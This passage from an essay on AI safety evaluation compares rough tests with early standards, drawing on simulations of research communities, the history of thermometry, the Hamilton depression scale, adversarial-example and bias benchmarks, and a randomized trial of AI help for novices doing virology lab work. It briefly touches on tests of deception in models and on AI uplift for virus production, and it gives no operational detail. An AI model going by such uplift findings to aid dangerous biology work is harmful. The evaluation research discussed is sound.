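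March then let the facts change, with a 2% chance per period for each one. The official view improved at first, then decayed until it was no better than chance, because once everyone agreed, they had nothing to learn from each other. Replacing about 10% of the people each period prevented the decay. The newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced, but some of their beliefs were both new and correct. AI evaluators are in a similar position, since the models they test change every few months.

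In March's model, however, the organization can always tell which people are more accurate than its official view. Without a reference test, AI evaluators often can't tell which of their methods is better, and having a variety of methods is of little use when they can't pick out the good ones.

March also considers when more variable performance is worth a lower average. Variability helps when many people compete and only the best result counts, but it hurts someone trying to avoid coming last. Developing new safety tests is like competing for first place, because the field can keep the best of many attempts and drop the rest. Relying on one untried test to decide whether to release a model is closer to trying not to come last.

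### Agreeing too soon

The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied what happens when researchers learn only about the methods they use. In the 2010 version of his model, each researcher starts with a rough estimate of how often each of two methods succeeds. In every round, researchers use the method that looks better to them, then revise their estimates using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with.

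If a run of bad luck makes the better method look worse, everyone may abandon it, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. This happens most easily when everyone sees everyone else's results, because one unlucky batch can persuade the whole community. If researchers in a ring hear only from their two neighbors, a few of them will probably keep using the better method until its good results spread. Zollman found that researchers in a ring took longer to agree but were right more often.

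Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the simulations with a wider range of settings and found that the ring's advantage usually disappears. Zollman had given the two methods success rates of 50% and 50.1%. With a gap that small, almost half of batches of 1,000 trials make the better method look worse than 50%. About a quarter do if the gap is 1 percentage point, and about 5% do if it is 2.5 points. In a community of ten, the ring's advantage was less than 2 percentage points when the gap between the methods was 1 point, and it was gone by 2.5 points.

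Larger communities also gained less from sparse communication. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original gap, the fully connected community was right 99.12% of the time and took 20 rounds on average to agree. The ring was right every time but took 1,977 rounds. Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that sparse communication helps only when the problem is hard, with few researchers, little data collected at a time, and methods that are nearly equally good.

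AI safety evaluation seems to fit this description fairly well, with few outside testers and samples as small as METR's 38 tasks. It is harder to say whether its methods are nearly equally good. Rosenstock and colleagues warn that their models are too simple for anyone to know which real communities they represent.

Even for hard problems, they think hiding results from colleagues is a poor solution. Some researchers could instead stubbornly keep investigating the less promising method, or everyone could demand more data before accepting or rejecting one. Either approach would work as well and still let researchers use all the available results. A related model by Kummerfeld and Zollman supports continued exploration. The ring did better when researchers tried the apparently worse method only 5% of the time, but the connected community did better when they tried it 35% of the time. These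 differences shrank as the problem became easier.

This result only partly supports rough testing. It favors keeping several methods in use, but smaller batches of data made the connected community more likely to settle on the wrong one. A field that relies on many small tests should therefore be slower to drop a method because of a single test.

Variety is also useful only for a time. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many things that help groups solve problems, from stubborn individuals to noisy communication, work by keeping different solutions under consideration while the group moves toward agreement. But *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* points out that the same mechanisms do harm when they stop a community from quickly adopting a theory that works.

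### Rewards for output

In the simulations so far, everyone reports their results honestly and everyone's work is equally careful. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, let the quality of the work vary. Their 100 simulated laboratories never cheat, but they differ in effort, *e*, on a scale from 1 to 100. In each time step, a laboratory begins a new study with probability 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ *e*, so careful laboratories do fewer studies. If *W* is the probability that a laboratory detects a true effect, the probability that it "detects" a false one is

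α = *W*/(1 + (1 − *W*)*e*).

In these calculations, one hypothesis in ten is true, and journals publish new findings only if they are positive. The table shows what the formulas imply for laboratories that detect 80% of true effects and test only new hypotheses.

| Effort | False-positive rate | Studies per 100 steps | True findings published | False findings published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5% | 62 | 5 | 3 |
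| 15 | 20% | 76 | 6 | 14 |
| 1 | 67% | 100 | 8 | 60 |

The least careful laboratory publishes almost nine times as many papers as the most careful one, mainly because its studies are over five times as likely to produce a positive result. Most of these positive results are false. It does only 1.6 times as many studies, so if journals published every result, it would publish only 1.6 times as many papers.

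Smaldino and McElreath simulated the evolution of laboratories over a million steps. At each step, one of the older laboratories closed, and one with a strong publication record founded a new laboratory that copied its methods with small random changes. When the laboratories' ability to detect true effects was held constant, effort fell steadily without any laboratory deciding to be careless, and most published findings ended up false.

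In Smaldino and McElreath's model, replication did not stop the decline in effort. Effort fell even when the penalty to a laboratory for a failed replication was 100 times what it had gained from publishing. It also fell, though more slowly, when half of all studies were replications. With enough replication, careful laboratories could do better on average, but the most successful laboratories were careless ones that had been lucky enough not to get caught, and others copied them.

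The model doesn't imply that decline is inevitable. Smaldino and McElreath did not test its sensitivity to every assumption. In a follow-up, *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019) simulate changes to publishing and to how funders choose among proposals, and find that these changes can slow the decline.

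AI evaluators could face a similar pressure, but one that leads to missed dangers instead of false discoveries. If developers give access mainly to outside testers who finish quickly and find little, those testers will get more work and their methods will spread, even if everyone involved is honest. This is a reason to worry about who chooses the evaluators, whether the evaluations are rough or rigorous.

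### How thermometry began without a standard

Unlike the simulated researchers, people building a new measure often can't see whether their method succeeded, because they have nothing to compare it with. Early thermometer makers had this problem, and *Inventing Temperature*, NYU lecture notes on the philosopher Hasok Chang's book of the same name, explains how they got around it.

In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that every workman marked his thermometers by his own standard, "without any agreement or reference to one another". Between about 1600 and 1730, people proposed reference points such as a candle flame, the first night frost, melting butter and the hottest water a hand could bear. Choosing among them seemed to require a circular argument. You need a thermometer to find out whether water always boils at the same temperature, but you can't mark the thermometer's scale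 without something that always happens at the same temperature.

Chang answers that people started from their sense of hot and cold, which was unreliable but good enough to tell them that fluids expand when heated. They used this fact to build thermoscopes, which show which of two things is warmer but not by how much. People could then use thermoscopes to correct the sense that had justified them. If you put one hand in hot water and the other in cold, and then both in lukewarm water, the water feels cool to one hand and warm to the other, but a thermoscope shows a single level. People also used thermoscopes to check which reference points stayed fixed, which let them build thermometers with numbers. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. Each stage of knowledge builds on the one before and can correct it, as long as the two agree well enough overall.

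The boiling point of water was less steady than people had hoped. In the 1770s, Jean-André De Luc found that water gets more than a degree hotter between the first bubbles and a full boil. He then spent four weeks shaking the dissolved air out of a flask of water, and it didn't boil until 112.2°C. Around the same time, a Royal Society committee was looking for reliable reference points, and Henry Cavendish recommended measuring the temperature of the steam instead of the water. This worked much better, though nobody knew why until about a century later, when John Aitken found that steam condenses at a steady temperature only because ordinary air is full of dust.

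A harder question was which fluid to use. Even though mercury, alcohol and water thermometers can all be made to agree at 0 and 100, when the mercury one reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one 26. De Luc mixed known amounts of ice-cold and boiling water, calculated what the mixture's temperature should be, and found that the mercury thermometer came closest. But John Dalton objected that De Luc had assumed that warming water by one degree always takes the same amount of heat, which nobody had established.

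In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault found a way to test thermometers without a theory of heat. According to NYU's notes, he checked only whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. Mercury thermometers did not agree. When an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury one made of crystal read 360.5°C and one made of ordinary glass read 354°C. Two air thermometers filled to different densities never differed by more than 0.29 degrees, even at about 340°C. Regnault decided to use only air thermometers to measure temperatures above 100°C. He still used mercury thermometers inside his apparatus to correct for air in some thin tubes, where their errors were too small to matter.

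Regnault's test can rule out a bad instrument, but passing it doesn't prove that an instrument is right. The bathroom scale on a thick carpet would have passed. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* emphasizes that Regnault had no final proof and had to judge when the agreement was good enough to build on.

Agreement between different kinds of instruments is stronger evidence. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured furnace heat by how much pieces of clay shrank. His critics used other methods, such as timing how long a hot object took to cool. According to Chang, quoted in NYU's notes, these methods were each "as poorly established as Wedgwood's own", and their main strength was that they agreed with one another. They relied on different physical effects, so they were unlikely to be wrong in the same way. The four cell tests for carcinogens discussed earlier lacked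 this independence.

The corrections were possible because people had several kinds of instruments, could use them all on the same phenomena, such as melting ice and steam, and compared each instrument both with others of its kind and with different kinds. AI evaluators already have plenty of instruments, but they have more trouble using them on the same phenomenon. Two teams can compare their tests only if they run them on the same version of a model with the same settings, and developers control access to both. Developers could help by letting evaluators keep using older versions.

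The measurements also changed what people meant by temperature. *History of 'temperature'* finds that the concept went through stages corresponding to four increasingly sophisticated types of measurement. Insisting on a precise definition in 1650 would probably have made a poor one permanent. Insisting on precise definitions of "deception" or "scheming" in AI models today may do the same.

But thermometry is a favorable example. Almost 250 years passed between the first thermometers and Regnault's work, and no urgent decisions depended on the result. Historians also chose to study a success, while other fields settled on early measures that never improved much.

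### Psychology's two problems

Psychology is a less flattering comparison, but probably a closer one. In the 2010s, psychologists discovered that many published findings did not hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. Small samples were one cause of this replication crisis. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioral sciences, covering papers from 1960 to 2011. On average, a study had only a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and this did not improve over the period, despite repeated warnings.

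If one hypothesis in ten is true and 5% of tests of false hypotheses come out positive, about 65% of positive findings are false at this level of power, compared with 36% at the usual target of 80% power. Few of these errors came to light, because researchers try to replicate less than 1% of psychological research, according to an estimate that Smaldino and McElreath cite.

Reformers responded by making hypothesis tests stricter. Many researchers now preregister their studies, publishing their hypothesis and analysis plan before they collect data. *Why Hypothesis Testers Should Spend Less Time Testing Hypotheses* (Scheel, Tiokhin and colleagues, 2020) describes a researcher filling in a preregistration form, who has to state which participants to exclude, which statistical method to use and what result would refute the hypothesis. Much of this feels like guesswork, and the only advice available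 is rules of thumb.

Scheel and colleagues think the reforms were necessary but revealed a deeper problem, that many psychologists are not ready to test hypotheses. A strict test requires a sound chain of reasoning from the theory to the predicted result. If nobody knows whether a questionnaire measures anxiety, for example, a failed prediction about anxiety could mean that either the theory or the questionnaire is wrong. Scheel and colleagues therefore recommend spending more time forming concepts, developing valid measures and working out what causes what before testing hypotheses.

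Exploring does not excuse sloppy work, and it has to be reported as exploration. Psychology's replication crisis followed decades of free exploration, but much of that exploration was presented as confirmation. A researcher can explore by trying ten analyses and reporting all ten, but reporting only the one that worked, as if it had been the plan all along, misleads readers.

The simulations support the same distinction. In March's and Zollman's models, communities benefit because different people believe or try different things. Worse data doesn't help them, and smaller batches of data make Zollman's communities more error-prone. In Smaldino and McElreath's model, careless studies fill the journals with false findings without adding any variety of methods.

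A young field has good reason to run small, cheap studies with new and unproven measures. These studies should still report failed runs, record the prompts, and include obvious comparisons, such as running a deception test on a model that has no reason to deceive. These precautions require little effort, and an evaluator with only three days can manage most of them. Larger samples and validated measures may take more time than the evaluator has, and it is reasonable to do without them as long as the report makes this clear.

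### When a field is ready to settle

Researchers are ready for strict tests when they can say in advance what would prove them wrong. Calin-Jageman (2022), in *Better Inference in Neuroscience*, would reserve significance tests for cases where researchers have derived a quantitative prediction, know enough to plan a good test, and can specify which results would confirm the hypothesis and which would make them reject it. An evaluator who predicts that a model will lie in 20% to 30% of a defined set of situations might be ready for such a test, but one who predicts only that it will be "somewhat deceptive" is not yet ready.

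Before settling on a measure, a field also needs evidence that the measure is consistent. Applied to AI, Regnault's test requires that two teams who separately build the same kind of evaluation and run it on the same model get nearly the same result. After that, measures that work in different ways should agree with each other. The four agent-safety benchmarks discussed earlier fail this second check. That may be partly because they test different behaviors, but it would still be premature to choose one as the standard measure of safety.

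A third sign is that one method is clearly better than its rivals. In Rosenstock and colleagues' simulations, agreeing quickly was dangerous only when the methods were hard to tell apart. When the gap between methods was large enough, the connected community settled on the right one almost every time, and further isolation only wasted time.

A field can settle some questions before others. The Royal Society's committee made recommendations on the reference points for thermometers in the 1770s, about 70 years before Regnault decided which fluid to trust. AI evaluators could likewise agree now on how to report sample sizes, prompts and failed runs, while leaving open which test of deception is best. Shared reporting rules would make their results easier to compare. Even after they choose a test, March's simulations of a changing world are a reason to keep spending part of the budget on alternatives.

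## Measures that became fixed too early

A field that settles on a poor measure may keep using it long after critics have explained its flaws. This has happened in psychiatry with a depression scale from 1960, and in AI research with tests of image classifiers, social bias and safety. Most of these measures began as quick, provisional tools, so they are relevant to both the case for rough evaluation and the case against early standards.

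### The Hamilton depression scale

In the late 1950s, psychiatrists testing the first antidepressants needed a way to tell whether patients were getting better. Max Hamilton, a British psychiatrist, devised a rating scale for people already diagnosed with depression and published it in 1960, using data from 49 men. A clinician interviews the patient and scores 17 symptoms, such as low mood, guilt and weight loss. Each symptom counts for up to 2 or 4 points, and the scores add up to a maximum of 52.

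Hamilton wrote that his depression scale had "room for improvement", and colleagues showed little interest at first. But it was quick to use and gave drug trials the single number they needed. Once early trials had used it, researchers comparing a new drug with an old one had a reason to use it too. *Standardizing the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale* (2001) describes it as the most widely used scale of its kind in the world, with interview guides, self-report forms and computer versions.

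In *The Hamilton Depression Rating Scale* (2004), Bagby, Ryder and colleagues reviewed 70 studies of the scale and asked whether this gold standard had become a hindrance. They found that the total score was mostly reliable and agreed reasonably well with other measures of depression. But patients with the same total can be ill in quite different ways. One item combines feelings of heaviness, backache and loss of energy, as Bagby explained in Psychiatry Online's *Is End Near for Popular Assessment Tool?* (2005). Someone who is tired all the time gets 2 points, while someone who weeps all the time may get 3 or 4. The scale counts hypochondria but not oversleeping or weight gain, and the standard diagnostic manual did the reverse. Bagby and colleagues wanted psychiatrists to retire the scale, preferably in favor of a new one. An earlier revision had kept all 17 items and many of their flaws.

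One defender of the scale called the review "a premature obituary" in a 2005 letter, *Why the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale Endures*. Depression is a varied illness, so a scale that records how much a patient is suffering should cover many symptoms and doesn't have to match a diagnostic manual. No rival had clearly done better. The claim that the Montgomery-Åsberg scale of 1979 was more sensitive to change rested on 35 patients. Another letter under the same title pointed out that only 13 of the 70 studies were in depressed patients, the only people Hamilton designed the scale for. This weakens the review's statistical evidence, but not its criticism of how the items are written. The drug company Eli Lilly had also partly funded the review, and drug companies would benefit from a scale that registered larger effects.

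Some critics believed that the Hamilton scale's flaws made antidepressants look less effective than they are. *Efficacy of new-generation antidepressants assessed with the Montgomery-Asberg Depression Rating Scale* (Hengartner, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2020) checked this by comparing 109 placebo-controlled trials that used the Hamilton scale with 28 that used the Montgomery-Åsberg scale. The drugs' average advantage over placebo was 0.27 standard deviations on the Hamilton scale and 0.30 on the Montgomery-Åsberg scale. The comparison is indirect, because different trials used the two scales, but the choice of scale seems to have made little difference to the average result.

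It could still matter for a particular drug. On the Hamilton scale, the average advantage over placebo was only 2.07 points, and three of the 17 items are about sleep. A sleeping pill that improved each of those items by one point would lower the total by 3 without relieving any other symptom. Regulators knew about this danger, and most trials now also report a score for core symptoms such as low mood. A comparison of existing drugs also can't show whether companies abandoned drugs that helped patients in ways the scale doesn't measure.

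No regulation kept the scale in place. The US Food and Drug Administration told Psychiatry Online that it had always been willing to accept other valid scales. But companies feared that leaving out the Hamilton scale would suggest they lacked confidence in their drug. The critics also had too many possible replacements to choose from. One of the 2005 letters proposed keeping only six of Hamilton's items, while *Dr. Bagby and Colleagues Reply* praised another scale as an excellent candidate.

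The change has been slow and partial. *From Resistance to Redesign* reports that newer trials of brain stimulation increasingly use the Montgomery-Åsberg scale, whereas many of the most important early ones used Hamilton's. To connect old and new results, researchers used data from 380 patients to derive formulas that convert one score into the other. The simplest method was typically off by about 2.7 to 4.8 points. Other researchers still use Hamilton's scale. *Avoidant Personality Traits and Avoidant Coping in Cognitive–Behavioral Therapy* uses it as the main outcome measure and cites Bagby's review as evidence that it is adequate.

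### Tiny changes to images

In the early 2010s, researchers discovered that an accurate image classifier could mislabel a picture after a change too small for people to see. This raised the question of whether classifiers were secure against people trying to fool them. The usual measure of this security became the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly after the worst possible change up to a fixed size. Size here means a mathematical distance between the pixel values of the original and changed images.

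Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, who helped establish this measure, intended it as a toy problem. They hoped it would make evaluation easy and that solutions would carry over to harder problems. By 2018, well over 50 papers had used essentially the same rules, and many presented their results as progress in security.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real product threatened by imperceptible changes to its inputs and couldn't find a convincing one. In the realistic cases they considered, such as spam and malware, attackers had no need to keep their changes imperceptible. A self-driving car also has to cope with stop signs that the wind has blown over, which tests of tiny pixel changes don't cover.

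Pixel distance is a poor proxy even for what people can see. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel hardly alters its appearance but usually produces a large distance, while other changes with the same distance are obvious. Evaluation also proved hard, because finding the worst possible change is computationally intractable in general. Evaluators instead use the worst change they can find, and a weak search makes a classifier look robust. Other researchers later showed that 18 proposed defenses were less robust than their inventors had reported.

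The solutions didn't carry over either. The best defense for handwritten digits had survived many attacks under the standard rules. When Gilmer and colleagues allowed larger changes that left the digit clearly readable, the defense's accuracy fell to 0%. Many defenses also made more mistakes on ordinary images, which is a drawback in any application.

Goodfellow was a co-author of this critique too, but disagreed with part of it. He thought that small changes were worth studying as basic research, and that evaluators should choose between classifiers by estimating the conditions they will face in use. Suppose a defense loses *L* in accuracy on ordinary images and gains *G* on images that someone has altered. It is better overall if the share of altered images is more than

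*L*/(*L* + *G*).

For one defense, this share was 7.1%, which means its gain was about 13 times its loss. Whether 7.1% is realistic depends on the application, and a researcher who reported only the standard measure didn't have to consider that question.

No single measure has replaced the old one. RobustBench, a public leaderboard started in 2020, still ranks classifiers on small changes, but it also ranks them on ordinary corruptions such as blur and noise.

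### Sentence pairs for social bias

Language models learn from human writing and can pick up its stereotypes. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers released several benchmarks that test for this with pairs of nearly identical sentences. In CrowS-Pairs, one sentence in each pair is more stereotyped than the other, and the score is the share of pairs in which the model assigns that sentence the higher probability. A score of 50% means no overall preference. StereoSet works similarly but adds a meaningless option to check the model's basic language ability. Winogender and WinoBias test whether a model relies on stereotypes about occupations when determining whom "he" or "she" refers to. All four run automatically and take little compute, and they quickly became common.

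Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021), in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, audited the four benchmarks by examining their sentences. They often couldn't tell which stereotype an item was about, or why it would be harmful. Some pairs differed in more than the social group they mentioned, so a model's preference for one sentence could have had nothing to do with the group. Depending on the benchmark, 0% to 58% of the items were free of the problems they cataloged.

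Flawed items add noise, and they also make a biased model look fairer than it is. Suppose a model prefers the stereotyped sentence in 80% of the sound pairs and in half of the flawed ones. If 42% of the pairs are flawed, its score is 0.58 × 80 + 0.42 × 50 = 67%, which is closer than 80% to the ideal of 50%.

StereoSet's combined score has a different problem. If *F* is the percentage of items on which the model prefers a meaningful sentence to the meaningless one, and *S* is the percentage on which it prefers the stereotype, the score is

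*F* × min(*S*, 100 − *S*)/50.

A model with *F* = 80 and *S* = 60 scores 64. A version with *F* = 95 and the same preference for stereotypes scores 76. Its developer could report progress on fairness even though only the model's grasp of language had improved. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) adds that StereoSet covers some social categories much more thoroughly than others, so a model can appear fairer overall while remaining biased on religion or gender.

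Newer benchmarks have partly replaced sentence pairs. One of them, BBQ, asks questions about short scenes. Some scenes leave out the information needed to answer, so a model that names a person anyway may be relying on a stereotype. For comparison, BBQ's designers added scenes that include the information. Questions about these scenes mostly test reading comprehension, but *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) reports that prominent developers such as Google DeepMind have presented scores on them as safety results.

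### Safety benchmarks that track capability

Ren and colleagues suspected that many safety benchmarks had the same fault, so that a developer could claim progress on safety just by training a more capable model. To check, they ran 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning. They put the scores on a common scale and used the first principal component, the weighted combination on which the models differed most, as each model's capability score. It accounted for 71% of the variation. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking by capability.

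| Benchmark | Intended subject | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Understanding of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Hard questions for research on supervising AI | 0.78 |
| BBQ, comparison questions | Social bias | 0.77 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Social bias | 0.29 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Restraint in text adventure games | −0.50 |
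| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

These correlations are high. If one component accounts for 71% of the variation in 12 benchmarks, a typical benchmark has a correlation of about √0.71, or 0.84, with that component. ETHICS and TruthfulQA are therefore almost indistinguishable from ordinary capability tests in how they rank models.

The choice of formula can produce the same effect. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers given with 70% confidence are correct 70% of the time. A common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the model's stated confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. A model that is right 60% of the time and always gives 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4²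 + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. A model that is right 95% of the time but always gives 85% confidence is less well calibrated, yet it gets a much better score of 0.95 × 0.15² + 0.05 × 0.85² = 0.0575. Across the chat models, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.96, whereas a measure of calibration error alone correlated with it at 0.20.

A high correlation with capability undermines a developer's claim that a higher score came from work on safety. Even this depends on why scores rise with capability, because the companies that can afford the most computing power may also do the most safety training. The correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is invalid. More capable models may really repeat fewer misconceptions, in which case TruthfulQA measures something real. The correlation isn't a flaw in GPQA either, because its questions were meant to be hard enough for experiments on how people can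 supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

A low correlation with capability doesn't guarantee quality either, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. CrowS-Pairs easily passes their check, although Blodgett and colleagues had found serious flaws in it three years earlier. Ren and colleagues also count MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test among the benchmarks with low correlations because the figures are negative. A developer can't use such a test to pass off a more capable model as a safer one, but a correlation of −0.67 is still a strong relationship with capability.

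The sample was also small, at 26 models. The 95% confidence interval for TruthfulQA runs from about 0.60 to 0.92, so its link with capability is secure. For CrowS-Pairs the interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.62, well past the 0.40 that Ren and colleagues use as the limit for a low correlation. The true uncertainty is larger, because several of the models belong to the same families. Some correlations shrank when Wang, Han and colleagues tested more models, which is a reason for caution in applying the 2024 figures to newer models or other benchmarks.

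What a benchmark measures can also change while its questions stay the same. When Lin, Hilton and Evans introduced TruthfulQA in 2021, the largest models were generally the least truthful, apparently because they had learned human misconceptions more thoroughly. Three years later, the more capable models did better, so the benchmark had largely stopped separating truthfulness from capability. Checking its questions in 2021 could not have revealed this. Ren and colleagues therefore recommend that designers report how strongly each new safety benchmark correlates with capability. This takes little work, but somebody has to repeat it as models change.

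### How a measure locks in

People often have good reasons to keep using a measure that they know is inferior. Suppose that a better measure is worth *g* to each study, and that being able to compare a study with all the others is worth *c*. If a share *s* of researchers use the old measure, someone who stays with it gets *cs*, and someone who switches gets *g* + *c*(1 − *s*). Switching is worthwhile only if

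*g* > *c*(2*s* − 1).

When everyone uses the old measure, *s* is 1, and switching alone is worthwhile only if the improvement is worth more than comparability with the entire field. If it is worth less, nobody will switch alone, even though everyone would be better off if they all switched together. If *g* is 0.4*c*, the rest have a reason to follow once more than 30% have switched. But if the early switchers split among several new measures, as the critics of the Hamilton scale did, each new measure offers less comparability and the old one stays in use longer.

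AI researchers, too, have kept using flawed data because it makes their results comparable. *It's COMPASlicated*, by Bao, Zhou and colleagues, discusses a dataset about criminal defendants that the news organization ProPublica published. Researchers who design fair algorithms often test them on this dataset because earlier papers did, without considering how complicated criminal justice data are. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (2024) describes a vicious cycle in which researchers keep returning to the same standard datasets and the same few social groups.

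Career incentives reinforce the habit. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces benchmarks in AI to the late 1980s, when the US defense research agency DARPA wanted to know whether the projects it funded were making progress. Beating the best previous score has since become the main way to justify a new method. A researcher who chooses an unfamiliar benchmark has no previous score to beat and must also persuade reviewers that the benchmark is good. Citing a famous measure is easier, and each citation makes the measure look a little safer to the next researcher. Hamilton's paper on the scale had collected almost 16,000 citations by about its fiftieth anniversary.

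Tools and training also make switching harder. Clinicians who have practiced with Hamilton's interview guides would have to learn new ones. AI evaluators have less to relearn, but they build software around particular benchmarks, and a benchmark that comes with a popular software package is the easiest to run. If a law or contract names a test, researchers can't drop it by agreeing among themselves. The Hamilton scale became almost as entrenched without any such rule, because companies guessed what regulators and colleagues would expect.

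Results can be less comparable than they seem, even when people keep a measure fixed to protect comparability. In 1990, Zitman and colleagues asked researchers for a copy of the Hamilton scale they had used, and only 4 of the 51 who replied had used a version that matched a published one. Small differences in prompts, tools or scoring can likewise make two results on the same AI benchmark hard to compare.

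One way to change measures is to use both for a while. A study that does so can still be compared with earlier work and gains the benefits of the better measure, so it is worthwhile whenever *g* is greater than the resources the extra test requires. In psychiatry, those resources include a clinician's time with every patient. Most AI benchmarks mainly require computing time, so AI researchers should find it easier to change measures, as long as they can still run the new test on old models. If a developer has withdrawn those models, the new measure will have no earlier results for comparison.

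### Benchmarks that people replaced or kept successfully

AI researchers have dropped many benchmarks easily. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from 1998, was for years a standard test for new methods. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that accuracy has reached about 99.87%, and researchers now regard the benchmark as solved. Models approached the human baseline on GLUE, a set of language tasks from 2018, within about a year, and many of the same researchers released a harder successor, SuperGLUE, in 2019.

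Everyone could see from the scores that both benchmarks had become too easy. Nobody had to prove that they were invalid, and researchers who kept using them could no longer show an improvement. Scores don't show in the same way that a benchmark measures the wrong thing. People could go on improving robustness to small changes for years, and a depression scale never becomes too easy. Replacing an easy benchmark with a harder one also doesn't guarantee a better measure. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite criticism that SuperGLUE's tasks don't adequately represent general language understanding, which harder questions wouldn't fix.

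Some early standards have worked well. CASP, a contest in predicting the shapes of proteins, began in 1994 and still used the same basic approach when Google DeepMind's AlphaFold far outperformed its rivals. Unlike AI safety evaluators, CASP's organizers can compare every prediction with the protein's actual shape, which laboratories determine by experiment. They also use new proteins in each round, so a team can't do well by memorizing the answers.

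### Standards that nobody chose

These histories support part of the case against early standardization. If a standards body had made small-change robustness the official measure of security in 2016, or TruthfulQA the official measure of honesty in 2022, developers would have had to keep improving scores that turned out to measure something else. Critics would have had to change the rule as well as people's habits. The CASP example suggests that early standardization is much safer when people can check the measure against a correct answer.

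But no standards body imposed any of these measures. Hamilton said his scale needed improvement, Goodfellow and colleagues were working on a toy problem, and the bias benchmarks spread because they were cheap and automatic. The qualities that make a rough test useful, such as speed, low cost and a simple score, also help it become the default. Advocates of rough testing can't assume a test will stay provisional just because its inventor calls it that. The designers of Winogender and BBQ also explained the limits of their benchmarks, and Ren and colleagues found that developers often ignore such advice.

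Shared measures also made results easier to combine and check. Hengartner and colleagues could pool results from 32,399 patients because 109 trials had used the same scale. Skeptics could show that 18 defenses fell short of their reported results because small-change robustness had precise rules. This would have been much harder if each inventor had chosen a different test. Even a flawed standard can make mistakes easier to find, but only the kind of mistakes it measures.

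The harm also varied. Replacing the Hamilton scale would probably have changed the estimated average benefit of antidepressants very little. Measuring robustness to small changes seems to have done more harm, at least as a guide to security, because researchers spent years on defenses that failed under other conditions. We can't tell from these cases how often early standards fail, because they all attracted critics. Nobody has a comparable list of poor measures that escaped attention, or of sound ones that people adopted early and had no reason to write about.

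Some faults take little work to find. Blodgett and colleagues needed to read the sentences and ask what each pair was supposed to measure, and Ren and colleagues needed scores that are mostly easy to collect. In a few days, an evaluator could read a sample of items and compare the test's results with a general capability score before publishing, while the test still has few users and is easy to change.

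## How slow controlled trials of AI compare with quick tests

Reading a benchmark's items may reveal that it measures the wrong thing, but it won't show how well a score predicts what people can do with a model. The most direct way to learn that is a randomized controlled trial, in which researchers randomly assign who may use AI and then compare the two groups. Since 2025, researchers have run such trials on two questions that matter for AI safety. One is whether AI can help a beginner do the laboratory work involved in making a virus. The other is whether it makes programmers faster, which affects how much AI could speed up its own development. Quick tests had already suggested that AI would help a lot with both.

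### Novices in a real laboratory

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But it was still unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do virology work, as Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial that followed, writes in METR's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* (2026).

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the biological safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour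 sessions between June 26 and August 22, 2025. Their five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and the staff who judged the samples didn't know who had used AI.

The main outcome, chosen in advance, was completing the cell, DNA and virus tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI more than doubling the success rate or cutting it by three quarters.

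No single task showed a significant difference in the full sample. Cell culture came closest, with success rates of 68.8% with AI and 55.3% without. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. But Hong and colleagues analyzed each of several tasks in two ways, so one significant result isn't strong evidence. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.

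The AI group made more partial progress, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In an analysis they designed after seeing the data, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42. The 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true value under their model, runs from 0.74 to 2.62.

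The trial was far more rigorous than a benchmark, but these intervals are wide because only nine people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate they saw without AI, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

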